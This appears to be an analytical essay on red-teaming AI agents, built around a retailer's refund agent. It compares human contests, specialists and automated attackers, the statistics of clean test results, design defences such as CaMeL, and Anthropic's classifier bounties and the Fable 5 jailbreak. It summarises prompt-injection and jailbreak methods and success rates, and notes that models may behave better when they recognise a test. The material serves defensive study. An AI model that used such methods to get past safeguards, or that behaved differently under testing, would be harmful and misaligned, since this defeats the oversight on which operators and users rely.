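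Contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. The headline rates exclude four warm-up scenarios. But contestants still made Opus 4.5 misbehave in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and Gemini in all 37.

Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts for every model. The increase didn't slow even for models that received many thousands of attempts, as it would have if the contestants had been running out of ideas. For a few models, it sped up when someone found an attack that worked in many scenarios and contestants reused it. A retailer that stops testing after its first few successful attacks therefore has no reason to think it has found most of the vulnerabilities.

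A few people found the most widely effective attacks. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked in several scenarios with only small changes of wording. Each of the first four came entirely from one person, and the largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This supports finding the right tester more than hiring more testers. The researchers caution that contestants may have used techniques they already knew, so these families don't prove that they invented new attacks.

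Attacks that beat strong models were also more likely to work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Those that beat Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A vendor that pays skilled people to break its best model therefore gets a set of saved attacks that will probably work on its cheaper models.

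In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI, a US government centre that helped to analyse the competition data, recommends contests because strong models now resist the fixed attacks in public benchmarks. Evaluators therefore need determined people to find out which attacks still work.

The contest was easier than real life in some ways, because contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off their filters. But each attack had to work in a single turn, which made it harder by ruling out the long arguments a dishonest customer would try. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

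The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on a separate Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, in which one attempt on Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. If the attempts had been independent, the figure for a hundred would have been 99%. Some scenarios evidently resisted every attack in the set, and it might be worth paying a person with a different idea to try those.

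### The 2026 rounds and the bounty

Gray Swan has made the contest a regular event. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Dziemian and colleagues had planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round. The rounds show that AI developers still pay for human attacks, but that is weaker evidence that human attackers are needed than a new comparison between people and machines would be.

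A three-week public bounty goes further by having people attack production agents, which include the finished software around the model as well as the model itself. This would address one of the main criticisms of the earlier contest, that vendors' filters were off. Reflection is funding part of the bounty, as are larger AI companies. Reflection's November 2026 report describes it as still running, so it had no final results by then. Gray Swan has also redesigned its platform to attract people of all backgrounds and launched a $300,000 challenge in October 2026, according to its *Latest News*.

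### Specialists

Many failures are visible only to someone who knows the field. A general tester can see that a medical chatbot has refused to discuss poison, but it takes a pharmacist to see that the dose in a friendly, well-written answer is safe for adults and dangerous for a child with kidney disease. Microsoft's team found that automatic judges are less reliable in medicine, security and weapons, so they are also unlikely to catch such an error.

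Reflection worked with subject experts to write the prompts for its 2026 child-safety tests. Some prompts sought harmful material, within legal limits on what testers may write. Others came from people who needed help, such as someone disclosing sexual abuse or a parent who wanted to recognise the signs of grooming. A tester who tries only forbidden requests would give full marks to a model that refuses everything, including the parent's question. It is plausible that the experts improved the tests, but Reflection didn't measure this by running the same exercise with general testers.

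Reflection's wider results suggest that specialists are most useful for testing requests that look more or less harmful than they are. Reflection sorted human-written requests in 15 areas of harm by how clear-cut they were. Its model, Beam, answered 87.7% of the plainly harmless requests and refused 94.7% of the plainly harmful ones. It answered only 70.8% of the legitimate requests that looked suspicious, and refused 83.4% of the harmful requests that looked innocent. Mistakes were most common on these last two kinds of request, which take knowledge of the subject to judge correctly.

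Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, gave Beam private challenges that it could not have memorised. Beam's average success on individual tasks was between 43% and 60%, depending on the type of task, and it completed none of the longer operations. Irregular concluded that the model could give skilled attackers limited help with narrow tasks but could not plan and carry out a realistic attack. That conclusion depends on knowing how real intrusions work, although a program could have produced the percentages. In late 2025, Gray Swan and the security-training company Hack The Box ran a contest in which people tried to break into computer networks by manipulating coding agents. For its *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, Gray Swan told entrants that traditional hacking skills would matter as much as AI skills.

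Specialists can also write the criteria that machines apply thousands of times. In Gray Swan's automated biology tests of Beam, a reply can earn up to 18 points for specific kinds of practical detail, and it counts as harmful once it reaches 13. Someone who knows laboratory work has to decide which details would help an attacker, because a general reader could easily give high marks to a reply that sounds expert but is wrong.

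The retailer's specialist already works at the refunds desk, so her twelve hours are probably the best use of time in the plan. She knows that some customers buy a new kettle and send back an old one in its box, that others complain about a late parcel on the day it arrives, and which of them give up when asked for a photograph.

### Cost, speed and uneven skill

Contests cost less than the cost objection implies. Dziemian's contest had a prize pool of $40,000, or about 15 cents per attempt and $4.63 per successful attempt. The spring 2025 contest paid $171,800, or less than 10 cents per attempt. These figures leave out staff, judging and model fees. They are also low because most contestants earn little or nothing. Shared equally, the prizes in each contest would have come to about $86 a person, in some cases for weeks of work.

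A medium-sized retailer can't easily attract 464 strangers, and might not want to teach them how its refunds work. It has to pay specialists by the hour, which makes the objection to this view much stronger. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. It also cites a benchmark on which the best models solved up to 61% of 70 challenges and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on difficult ones. Gray Swan announced a December 2025 study it conducted with Stanford, in which agents outperformed most human professionals in ordinary security testing at a fraction of the cost.

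Defenders of human testing can accept all of this, because a few exceptional people may still find attacks that the program misses. In the first of these studies, people also chose the automated methods and decided where to use them. Speed matters less when a product limits the number of tries. If the refund agent locks an account after five odd messages, a program that needs 800 queries is a smaller threat than a person who thinks for an hour before each message.

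The objection that should worry a buyer most is that human testers vary in skill. If one tester in ten could find a particular hole, two testers chosen at random would have a 19% chance of finding it, and ten would have a 65% chance. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is real, since only one of their three full participants beat the program. Contests solve this by recruiting many testers. A retailer that can afford only two has to choose them well, and contest records can help identify skilled testers. Gray Swan had hired or contracted more than fourteen of its own contest winners by the time Croft wrote.

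Even careful people disagree about how to classify replies. Reflection had three people sort each of 600 replies into categories such as answer, refusal and request for clarification. Their agreement was 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.8 when refusals and helpful redirections counted as one category. A second person therefore needs to check human judgments of borderline replies.

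### The testers' welfare

People who test a model for harmful output have to read that output. In 2026 Reflection bought 1,500 hours of outside human testing on subjects that included suicide, sexual crime, child safety and violence. Nasr and colleagues' contestants took part voluntarily after the organisers explained the purpose and the risks, and the researchers anonymised the data. Consent at the start does little for someone who is still reading about self-harm in the sixth week, which is why OpenAI's guidance also calls for mental-health support.

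A program can write disturbing requests and process the replies without suffering, but people may still have to review the results. At Reflection, the safety team read the harmful conversations that its automated attackers produced, to check them against company policy. If a program makes 200 attempts in each of 50 scenarios and 5% succeed, that is 500 harmful conversations, more than a person would write by hand in the same time. A team can reduce the load by having people read a sample, sharing the worst subjects among several readers, and letting any reader drop a subject without giving a reason. The retailer's testers face much less of this because they will mostly read arguments about kettles, but anyone who tests the agent for abuse should also be free to drop a subject.

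### The machine results of 2026

GPT-Red beat human contestants, reversing the 2025 result that this view most often relies on. GPT-Red had far more access than a contestant, but people who hold this view can't treat the 2025 result as current. The contest studies by Nasr, Dziemian and their colleagues also used models from 2025, so neither shows how well people would do against Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

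People have been losing ground in ordinary hacking contests as well. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) examines contests in which players break into practice systems to find hidden text. Agents now reliably solve many kinds of problem, though others still needed people in mid-2026. The software around a model mattered more than moving to the next model generation, so a test team may be able to improve its machine attacker without waiting for a new model.

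The same paper describes a dispute among players that bears on where human testers will come from. Some see writing good instructions for a machine as a skill like any other. Others think players who let the machine solve the problem miss the struggle that builds expertise. If the second group is right, beginners who hand the easy problems to machines may never become the few experts who can solve the hard ones.

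A shortage of experts could also weaken some automated attackers. Shade, which Gray Swan used on Beam, was trained partly on techniques that people had used in Gray Swan's contests. GPT-Red depends less on people, though OpenAI still chooses where it attacks and what it aims for.

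## The view that testing before release deserves little weight

A fourth group thinks a test before release should count for little in the decision to release a product, whoever does the attacking. They make four arguments. A test can show that a defence is broken but never that it is sound. Passing a test reassures people more than it should, and some companies may test mainly to get that reassurance. The product and its attackers both change after release. Money spent on attacks could instead go into building a product that can't do much harm when an attack works. Few critics hold all four views, and hardly any would abolish testing, but they would rely mostly on other measures and spend most of the retailer's 180 hours on those.

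### What a clean result can prove

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a group of experts for governments, warns that a red team may find no risks even when the risks are high. Testers often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources. The choice of testers, their instructions, the number of rounds and the model's tools can all affect what they find, so two teams could attack the same refund agent and report different results.

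Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result, such as 300 failed repeats in the retailer's plan, should change anyone's mind. Suppose a manager is weighing two possibilities: attacks succeed at a worrying rate *p*₁, or at a lower, acceptable rate *p*₀. Each failed attempt multiplies the odds of the worrying rate by (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀), so after *n* failures the multiplier is

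Λ = [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]^*n*

A Λ close to 1 means that the manager has learned almost nothing from the test. If all 300 attempts fail and the choice is between success rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.22, so a manager who began with even odds should now put the chance of the 1% rate at 18%. The same result is weaker evidence when the rates are lower. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.86, and the manager's estimate moves only from 50% to 46%.

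When *p*₀ is half of *p*₁, halving the odds takes about 1.39/*p*₁ clean attempts. That is about 138 attempts if *p*₁ is 1%, and about 100,000 if *p*₁ is one in 72,000. Kaur checked eight existing test suites against this limit and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If the refund agent leaks a shopper's address once in 100,000 conversations, the retailer will learn little about the leak from any test it can afford.

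Kaur, however, argues that critics who call such tests worthless are wrong about common failures. When 520 attempts all fail, the odds that the success rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall about fourteenfold, which is strong evidence against the higher rate.

A skilled attacker's failure can be much stronger evidence than the failure of a fixed prompt. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-team campaign breaks an unsafe product 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failure by that campaign gives about as much evidence as 4,400 clean results from fixed prompts that work one time in a thousand on the unsafe product. But if the campaign would break both products 90% of the time, its failure gives no evidence about which one the testers faced.

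The retailer doesn't know these rates for its two specialists, but it could estimate them roughly by also having the specialists attack an early version of the agent with a known flaw. If they can't break that version, their failure to break the finished agent means little. Even good testers can be misled when the model recognises a test and behaves better during it, and Kaur points out that more tests of the same kind can then add very little.

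### False assurance

Critics use the term "security theatre" for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, applied it to AI companies after studying six red-teaming exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The goals were often vague. Testers with little time kept returning to the areas where harmful replies were easiest to get, so harder areas may have gone untested. Organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only half the cases, and there was no standard for what they should disclose. Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies might use red-teaming effectively in private, but objected that companies and officials presented it as the answer to every risk, which "verges on security theater".

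Those exercises are old now, and some developers have since published their testers' hours, attempts and successes, but the complaint persists. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, call the exercise performative unless someone tracks the findings, fixes them and checks the fixes. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, describes red-teaming as "the last pass", done after development is finished, when any serious finding means expensive rework. One tester said leaders had begun to hint that the team's approach was unsustainable, and that "They want the blue team to win." In some organisations, testers only checked whether a model would produce words on a list. Interviews like these show that the pressure exists, but not how common it is.

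A pass can also do harm by encouraging the retailer to take a bigger risk. Suppose the refund agent passes its test with a $200 limit, and the launch manager uses the result to argue for $1,000. At the higher limit, the agent would be no easier to fool, but each successful attack could cost five times as much. Cancelling the test wouldn't necessarily help, since a manager with no results can be just as confident. Stating in the test report which version, attacks and limit the pass covers would help more.

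### Changes after release

If the retailer edits its agent's instructions once a week, the agent will be 13 edits past the tested version within three months. The retailer's saved attacks will catch the return of an old fault but probably not a new kind of fault. Quick patches weaken the one-chance argument for hosted products, but each one also creates a version that nobody has fully tested.

Attackers and customers change too. Majumdar and colleagues compare red-teaming to acceptance testing, the final check before a buyer accepts ordinary software, and point out that no amount of such testing can anticipate every problem. They want companies to start much earlier, by questioning whether the product needs AI at all, and to keep monitoring and evaluating the product. Their argument supports spreading the work over the product's life, which leaves room for a test before release.

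### Defence by design

Designers can instead assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the harm they can do. According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

The easiest way to do this is to take permissions away. The refund agent needs access to only one customer's orders, so it shouldn't be able to open anyone else's. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that applies a version of this to coding agents. CapScope sets the agent's permissions from a trusted policy before the agent reads anything untrusted, then checks every action against them. An instruction hidden in a file may still change what the model tries to do, but it can't widen the agent's permissions.

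Human approval is useful for acts that nobody can undo, but it takes staff time, and few approvers can stay alert through hundreds of routine requests. Suppose someone has to approve 400 refunds a day at 20 seconds each. The job takes more than two hours, and by the second hour they will probably be clicking without reading. Approving only the 40 largest takes 13 minutes. The approval screen should also take the recipient and amount directly from the payment software, because a fooled agent's summary could hide the theft, as agents' replies did in Dziemian's contest.

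Some designers go further and fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, explains how it works. Suppose a member of staff asks the agent to refund an order if the courier's email confirms that the parcel came back:

1. A planning model sees only the staff member's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, checks whether it confirms the return, looks up the order and pays the refund.
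2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and makes every call to a tool.
3. When the program needs to know what the email says, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, which has no tools. That model can only return a value, such as "yes".
4. The interpreter stores the value with a label that controls how the program may use it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs policies, which are short pieces of ordinary code. One policy might reject any refund whose destination came from an email.

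The programmer Simon Willison had earlier proposed the split between the two models. The split stops an email from adding a step to the plan, but an attacker could still change a value that the plan uses, such as the account number for the refund. CaMeL adds the labels and policies to prevent this.

The guarantee is narrow. An email can't make the agent do anything outside the plan or supply a value that the policies forbid, but it can still contain false information. If a thief forges the courier's message, the second model will answer "yes" and the shop will refund a kettle that was never returned, although the policy ensures that the money goes to the card that paid for it. A dishonest customer in the chat window is a bigger problem, because the customer is the user and CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. The retailer would have to treat customers' messages as untrusted too, and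 write its refund rules into the policies.

### What these designs cost

A plan written in advance doesn't work for tasks in which the next step depends on something the agent reads along the way. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, finds that most of them can't support such tasks. One email in the support mailbox asks for a refund, the next changes a delivery address, and the third complains about a driver, so nobody can plan the work before opening them. The retailer could still use prepared plans if the second model sorted each email into one of five types, each with its own plan, and sent everything else to staff, but the agent would be less flexible in exchange for being safer.

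The planning model also needs a description of what each tool's output will look like, because it writes the program before receiving any. Ordinary agents can work this out as they go. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the researchers had to add this information to every tool description before CaMeL was reasonably useful. They consider this a modest task that a team does once for each set of tools.

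CaMeL also costs more to run. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an undefended agent on the median task. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the design to agents that operate a screen, the extra models cost $5.40 over 17 tasks. Adding checks to tell genuine parts of the screen from fakes raised the cost to between $11.57 and $18.37.

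A retailer could tolerate paying three times as much per conversation, but would find a less useful agent harder to accept. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded in 17.5% of newly written cases with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, a looser defence, attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 test cases, so the gap between 2.5% and 7.5% may come from two attacks.

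*CapLite* (2026) reports a much larger test, on agents that run on small models. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. Three looser defences let through 214, 435 and 676 attacks, but their agents completed between 35% and 41% of tasks while under attack, compared with about 29% for CaMeL. The paper's own defence stopped every attack and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, using less than a fifth of the text. The defence's inventors ran the comparison, so an outside team should repeat it. The refund agent has only a few kinds of task, which suits plans written in advance. Its completion rate might therefore fall less than these agents' rates did, but the retailer would have to measure that.

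### Measures after release

Critics also want to spend more on finding and limiting failures once customers are using the product. The table compares five measures with testing before release.

| Measure | What it can catch that a test may miss | What a test can catch sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Attacks nobody imagined; customers who set off the filter again and again | Harm that happens before staff react, or that leaves no trace in the logs |
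| Bug bounty | Ideas from strangers with plenty of time, working on the current version | Holes that criminals find first or that bounty hunters sell elsewhere |
| Incident reporting | Faults that have already hurt another company using the same model | Faults that nobody notices or admits |
| Quick patches | Nothing by themselves; they shorten the time that a known hole stays open | Harm done before the patch, and new faults that the patch creates |
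| Staged release | Failures that appear only with real customers, while few people can be hurt | Rare failures |

Staged release helps less with rare failures because the first group of customers is small. If the shop opens its agent to 500 conversations, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has about a 5% chance of appearing. A machine attacker that tries to cause the failure may find it sooner.

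Anthropic has published plans for most of these measures. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it promises round-the-clock monitoring of the channels where people report serious jailbreaks, a bounty programme for outside researchers, and quick notice to governments about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It is also drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Developers could then deal with the worst reports first. A retailer could similarly rank reports of a trick by how much someone could steal with it and how many customers could copy it.

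### A safeguard tested in private, then in public

The best-documented case is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters that read a user's messages and a model's replies and block dangerous content. Anthropic trains them on examples that a model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field such as chemical weapons.

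*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the private test, for which Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them took an active part, and together they spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, though nine showed more than six such answers. Willison was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted as success, since a method that gets answers to some of the questions would also expose worrying gaps.

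The system the human testers attacked refused about 44% of ordinary users' traffic, so no company could have sold it. Anthropic then built a practical version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In a test with 10,000 machine-written attacks, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The human testers had never attacked this version, which illustrates the critics' third point.

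In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days. Over the next two days, four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The public attackers succeeded after spending about as much time as the private testers. They had an automatic grader that told them at once how they were doing, while most private testers got one submission and one retry. The questions also differed, and the filters probably did too. Anthropic points out that real criminals would have no such grader, and that in normal use it could have investigated repeat offenders and updated the filters. Even so, anyone who had treated the private result as proof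 would have been wrong about the public one. But the public challenge was also a test before release. Anthropic hadn't yet put the filters on its products when this more open test revealed what the more closed one had missed.

Anthropic kept paying outsiders to test later versions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack gets useful answers to more than five of eight questions.

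| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads each reply together with the request | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first filter, stronger second one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The trend is good, but the last step is weaker evidence than it looks. If the production version were as vulnerable as the one before it, testers would still have found one vulnerability or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the previous generation, the chance of such a good result would be about 12%. Cunningham and colleagues also mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-filter version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paid testers had found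 none that answered every question in comparable detail.

### Fable 5 and the cost of a late discovery

The public test of Claude Fable 5 was much more disruptive. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, as a safer version of Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the month before the release, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak, citing its filters and extensive red-teaming. Researchers at Amazon then got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time,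 so it switched the model off for everyone until July 1.

People disagree about whether the safeguards failed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) concludes that users bypassed the restriction within days. Anthropic replies that the method reached only routine defensive work, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It also says government testers examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also judges the jailbreak minor, but admits to knowing little about the details. Schneier on Security counts any bypass as a failure, whereas Anthropic judges the safeguards by how much harm the bypass made possible. The published evidence favours Anthropic's view that the bypass did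 not make much harm possible, though Anthropic supplied most of that evidence.

After the discovery, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive. Techzine reports that OpenAI, apparently alarmed by the episode, chose a staggered release for GPT-5.6. Anthropic had said at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Critics can fairly question the value of passing the tests if the company expected some jailbreaks to succeed, and Anthropic can answer that its tests were meant to prevent the serious ones. At the end of June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

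### Why supporters still want the test

Supporters of testing reply that safer designs also contain mistakes. CaMeL's policies are code that someone has to write, and a shop could easily forget that customers can edit the delivery address on their own accounts. In the private classifier test, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that the filter had worked and the software around it hadn't. After the filter flagged a reply, users could still receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words. A review of the filter alone would have missed this flaw, which was found while only testers were using the system.

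Tests can also improve the design. Further testing of the previous generation of classifiers showed that attackers could disguise a reply so that it looked harmless when read without the request. Anthropic responded with a filter that reads the request and reply together, and testers then found about half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt.

The cost argument is sound, but testing late reduces the saving. Fixing the 128-token flaw did not interrupt service for any customers, while the Fable 5 bypass left all customers without a product for nearly three weeks. The organisations in the interview study benefited less because they tested after development had finished, when faults were already expensive to repair.

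Safety in Gray Areas' *Red-teaming*, an essay by a practitioner, concedes that red-teaming is slow and lacks common standards, and that two exercises on the same model can look completely different. The author still considers red-teaming essential because it turns "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns", which can lead to better filters and to precautions outside the AI system, such as tighter controls on dangerous materials.

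The retailer can apply the critics' advice by putting the original-card rule and the one-day hold on large refunds in place, and closing off access to other customers' orders, before it hires anyone to attack the agent. The two specialists can then spend their 60 hours looking for ways around the card rule, rather than proving that a stranger can redirect a refund. They can also look for ways customers could talk the agent into refunds they don't deserve, which a rule about cards won't prevent.

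## Whether people and machines find different weaknesses

The retailer is about to pay two specialists for 60 hours of attacks and run a program overnight. It needs both only if each finds faults that the other misses. If the program found every fault the specialists found, the retailer could save their fees.

The two best-known comparisons seem to contradict each other. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that when people and a search program competed on 29 scenarios, people broke all of them and the program broke 69%. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%.

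### Why people won in 2025 and a machine in 2026

| | Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine attacker | An ordinary model with written instructions | A model with long special training in attacking |
| What the machine saw | The agent's output and a score from 1 to 10 | The agent's actions, often with judges' scores and word probabilities |
| What people saw | The agent's reasoning and actions, live | The conversation and the agent's response |
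| Tries | Up to 800 per scenario for the machine, no common number for people | A set limit for the machine, no common number for people |
| People taking part | Up to about 500, against one run of the program | 464, spread over 13 models |
| Scenarios | 29 combinations of task, defence and model | Scenarios from a public contest, with GPT-5.1 as the defender |
| Human score | Pooled, so one success by anyone counted | Probably an average |

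The last row may matter as much as the first. OpenAI describes the 13% as a share of scenarios in its announcement, but as an average success rate in its paper. An average fits the contest data better. Dziemian and colleagues, who ran the original contest, found that contestants together broke even the most resistant of the 13 models in 35% of scenarios. A pooled score of 13% against GPT-5.1 would be far lower, although OpenAI used its own copy of the contest, so the rates needn't match exactly.

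A crowd is a much stronger opponent than an average contestant. If each person had an independent 13% chance of breaking each scenario, thirteen people together would break 84% of them, the same share as GPT-Red. Real chances aren't independent, because most people fail on the hard scenarios, so it would take more than thirteen people to match GPT-Red. Nasr and colleagues had warned against using the average, since open contests attract beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly.

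People also had less opportunity to attack GPT-5.1, which the organisers added when the second wave of the contest began. It received fewer attempts than any other model.

The automated attacker had also improved. The 2025 program usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, so extending the same run would probably have achieved little. GPT-Red could practice its attacks on the defender, and it kept finding more successful ones as OpenAI gave it more computing power. In short, a crowd beat an untrained program in 2025, and a trained program with good access beat something like an average contestant in 2026. Neither comparison tested a crowd against a trained program on equal terms.

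The results also show little about whether people and machines find the same weaknesses. In 2025, people broke nine scenarios that the program missed, and the program broke none that people missed, but two attackers can break the same scenario through different faults. For 2026, OpenAI gives a success rate for each side without listing which scenarios each broke. Even if both rates are shares of the same scenarios, the 13% that people broke could all be among the 84% that the machine broke, or all among the 16% that it missed. The retailer would drop its specialists in the first case and keep them in the second.

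One result suggests that people and machines find similar weaknesses. An early version of GPT-Red fooled the defender with text that imitated the defender's own reasoning, which OpenAI considered a new class of attack. Human contestants were using the same strategy. When Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest's attacks into 27 strategies, this one had the highest success rate, at 4.3%.

### People with programs and people without

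*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks made by hand and with programs on the same targets. It analyses 400 days of data from Crucible, a free practice site run by the researchers' employer, Dreadnode. Supporters of automation cite its 214,271 attempts and its success rates of 69.5% for automated attacks and 47.6% for manual ones. In each of 30 challenges, users tried to make a protected language model reveal information such as a secret string or the contents of a hidden database table. They could type into a chat window or send messages from a program.

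Only 1.97% of individual attempts worked, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. The 69.5% and 47.6% success rates also count one user's work on one challenge as a single case, however many attempts it took. Users ran a program in 347 cases, about 5% of the total. They solved the challenge in 76.9% of the 160 cases in which they used only programs, and in 63.1% of the 187 in which they also worked by hand.

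Mulla and colleagues had to infer which users were running programs. They split each user's activity into sessions, starting a new one after a gap of more than five minutes. They counted a session of up to ten requests as manual, and one with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, as automated. They classified the rest with a statistical classifier and two language models, counting a session as automated if either language model labelled it that way. They report 868 automated sessions in all, but also that one of the two models flagged 881, so the counts don't quite add up. They accept that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated. This could make automation look more successful than it was, because a person who works steadily for hours looks more like a program, and is also more likely to succeed, than one who gives up after three messages.

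A bigger problem is that users chose their own method, and people who can write an attack program probably know more about security than those who can't. Suppose that a fifth of the manual cases came from experts who would solve 70% of challenges by either method, and the rest from beginners who would solve 42%. The manual success rate would then be 47.6%, the published figure, and the automated rate would be about 70% if only experts wrote programs. The whole gap could appear even if programs made no difference. These proportions are invented, but 41.1% of Crucible's users never solved anything, so it had many beginners.

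Automated sessions also averaged more attempts than manual ones, 472.5 compared with 8.0. Persistence is one of a program's main advantages, so it would be wrong to remove its effect entirely. But the study can't show how the two methods compare for the same money or number of attempts.

For speed, selection favors manual attacks instead. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues point out that someone who can solve a challenge in five minutes has no reason to write a program for it. The quick successes are therefore manual, and programs are used on challenges that people have already struggled to solve by hand.

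Results for individual challenges weakly suggest that manual and automated attacks have different strengths. Automated attacks had the higher success rate in 25 of the 30 challenges, and manual attacks in the other five. In one challenge, nine of the roughly sixteen people who used programs succeeded and none of the seventeen who worked by hand did, a gap too large to be chance. In another, seven people succeeded by hand and nobody succeeded with a program, but only about two had tried one.

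Mulla and colleagues attribute such differences to programs being better suited to systematic searches and people to creative leaps. Two of their examples fit this explanation. A program got into the hidden table on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped, and a person obtained a secret string in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a guessing game. But people were faster by a median of 13 minutes on the challenges that the researchers classed as systematic exploration, which fits the explanation less well.

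Mulla and colleagues also compare how often the two methods succeeded. They don't compare the weaknesses each method exploited, although Crucible logged the text of every attempt. Because people used the programs to carry out the automated attacks, the study is good evidence that people with such programs are dangerous, but much weaker evidence about what a machine would find on its own.

### What the overlap can show

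Suppose people find 40 distinct faults in a product, machines find 60, and 24 of these faults appear on both lists. Together they find 40 + 60 − 24 = 76 faults. Testing with machines alone would have missed 16 of them, and testing with people alone would have missed 36.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many faults nobody has found. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count the fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The machines found 24 of the people's 40 faults, or 60%. If they found 60% of all faults, then their 60 faults are 60% of the total, which must be 100:

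total ≈ people's faults × machines' faults / shared faults = 40 × 60 / 24 = 100

About 24 faults would still be undiscovered. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and the usual 95% range for the total number of faults is about 80 to 118.

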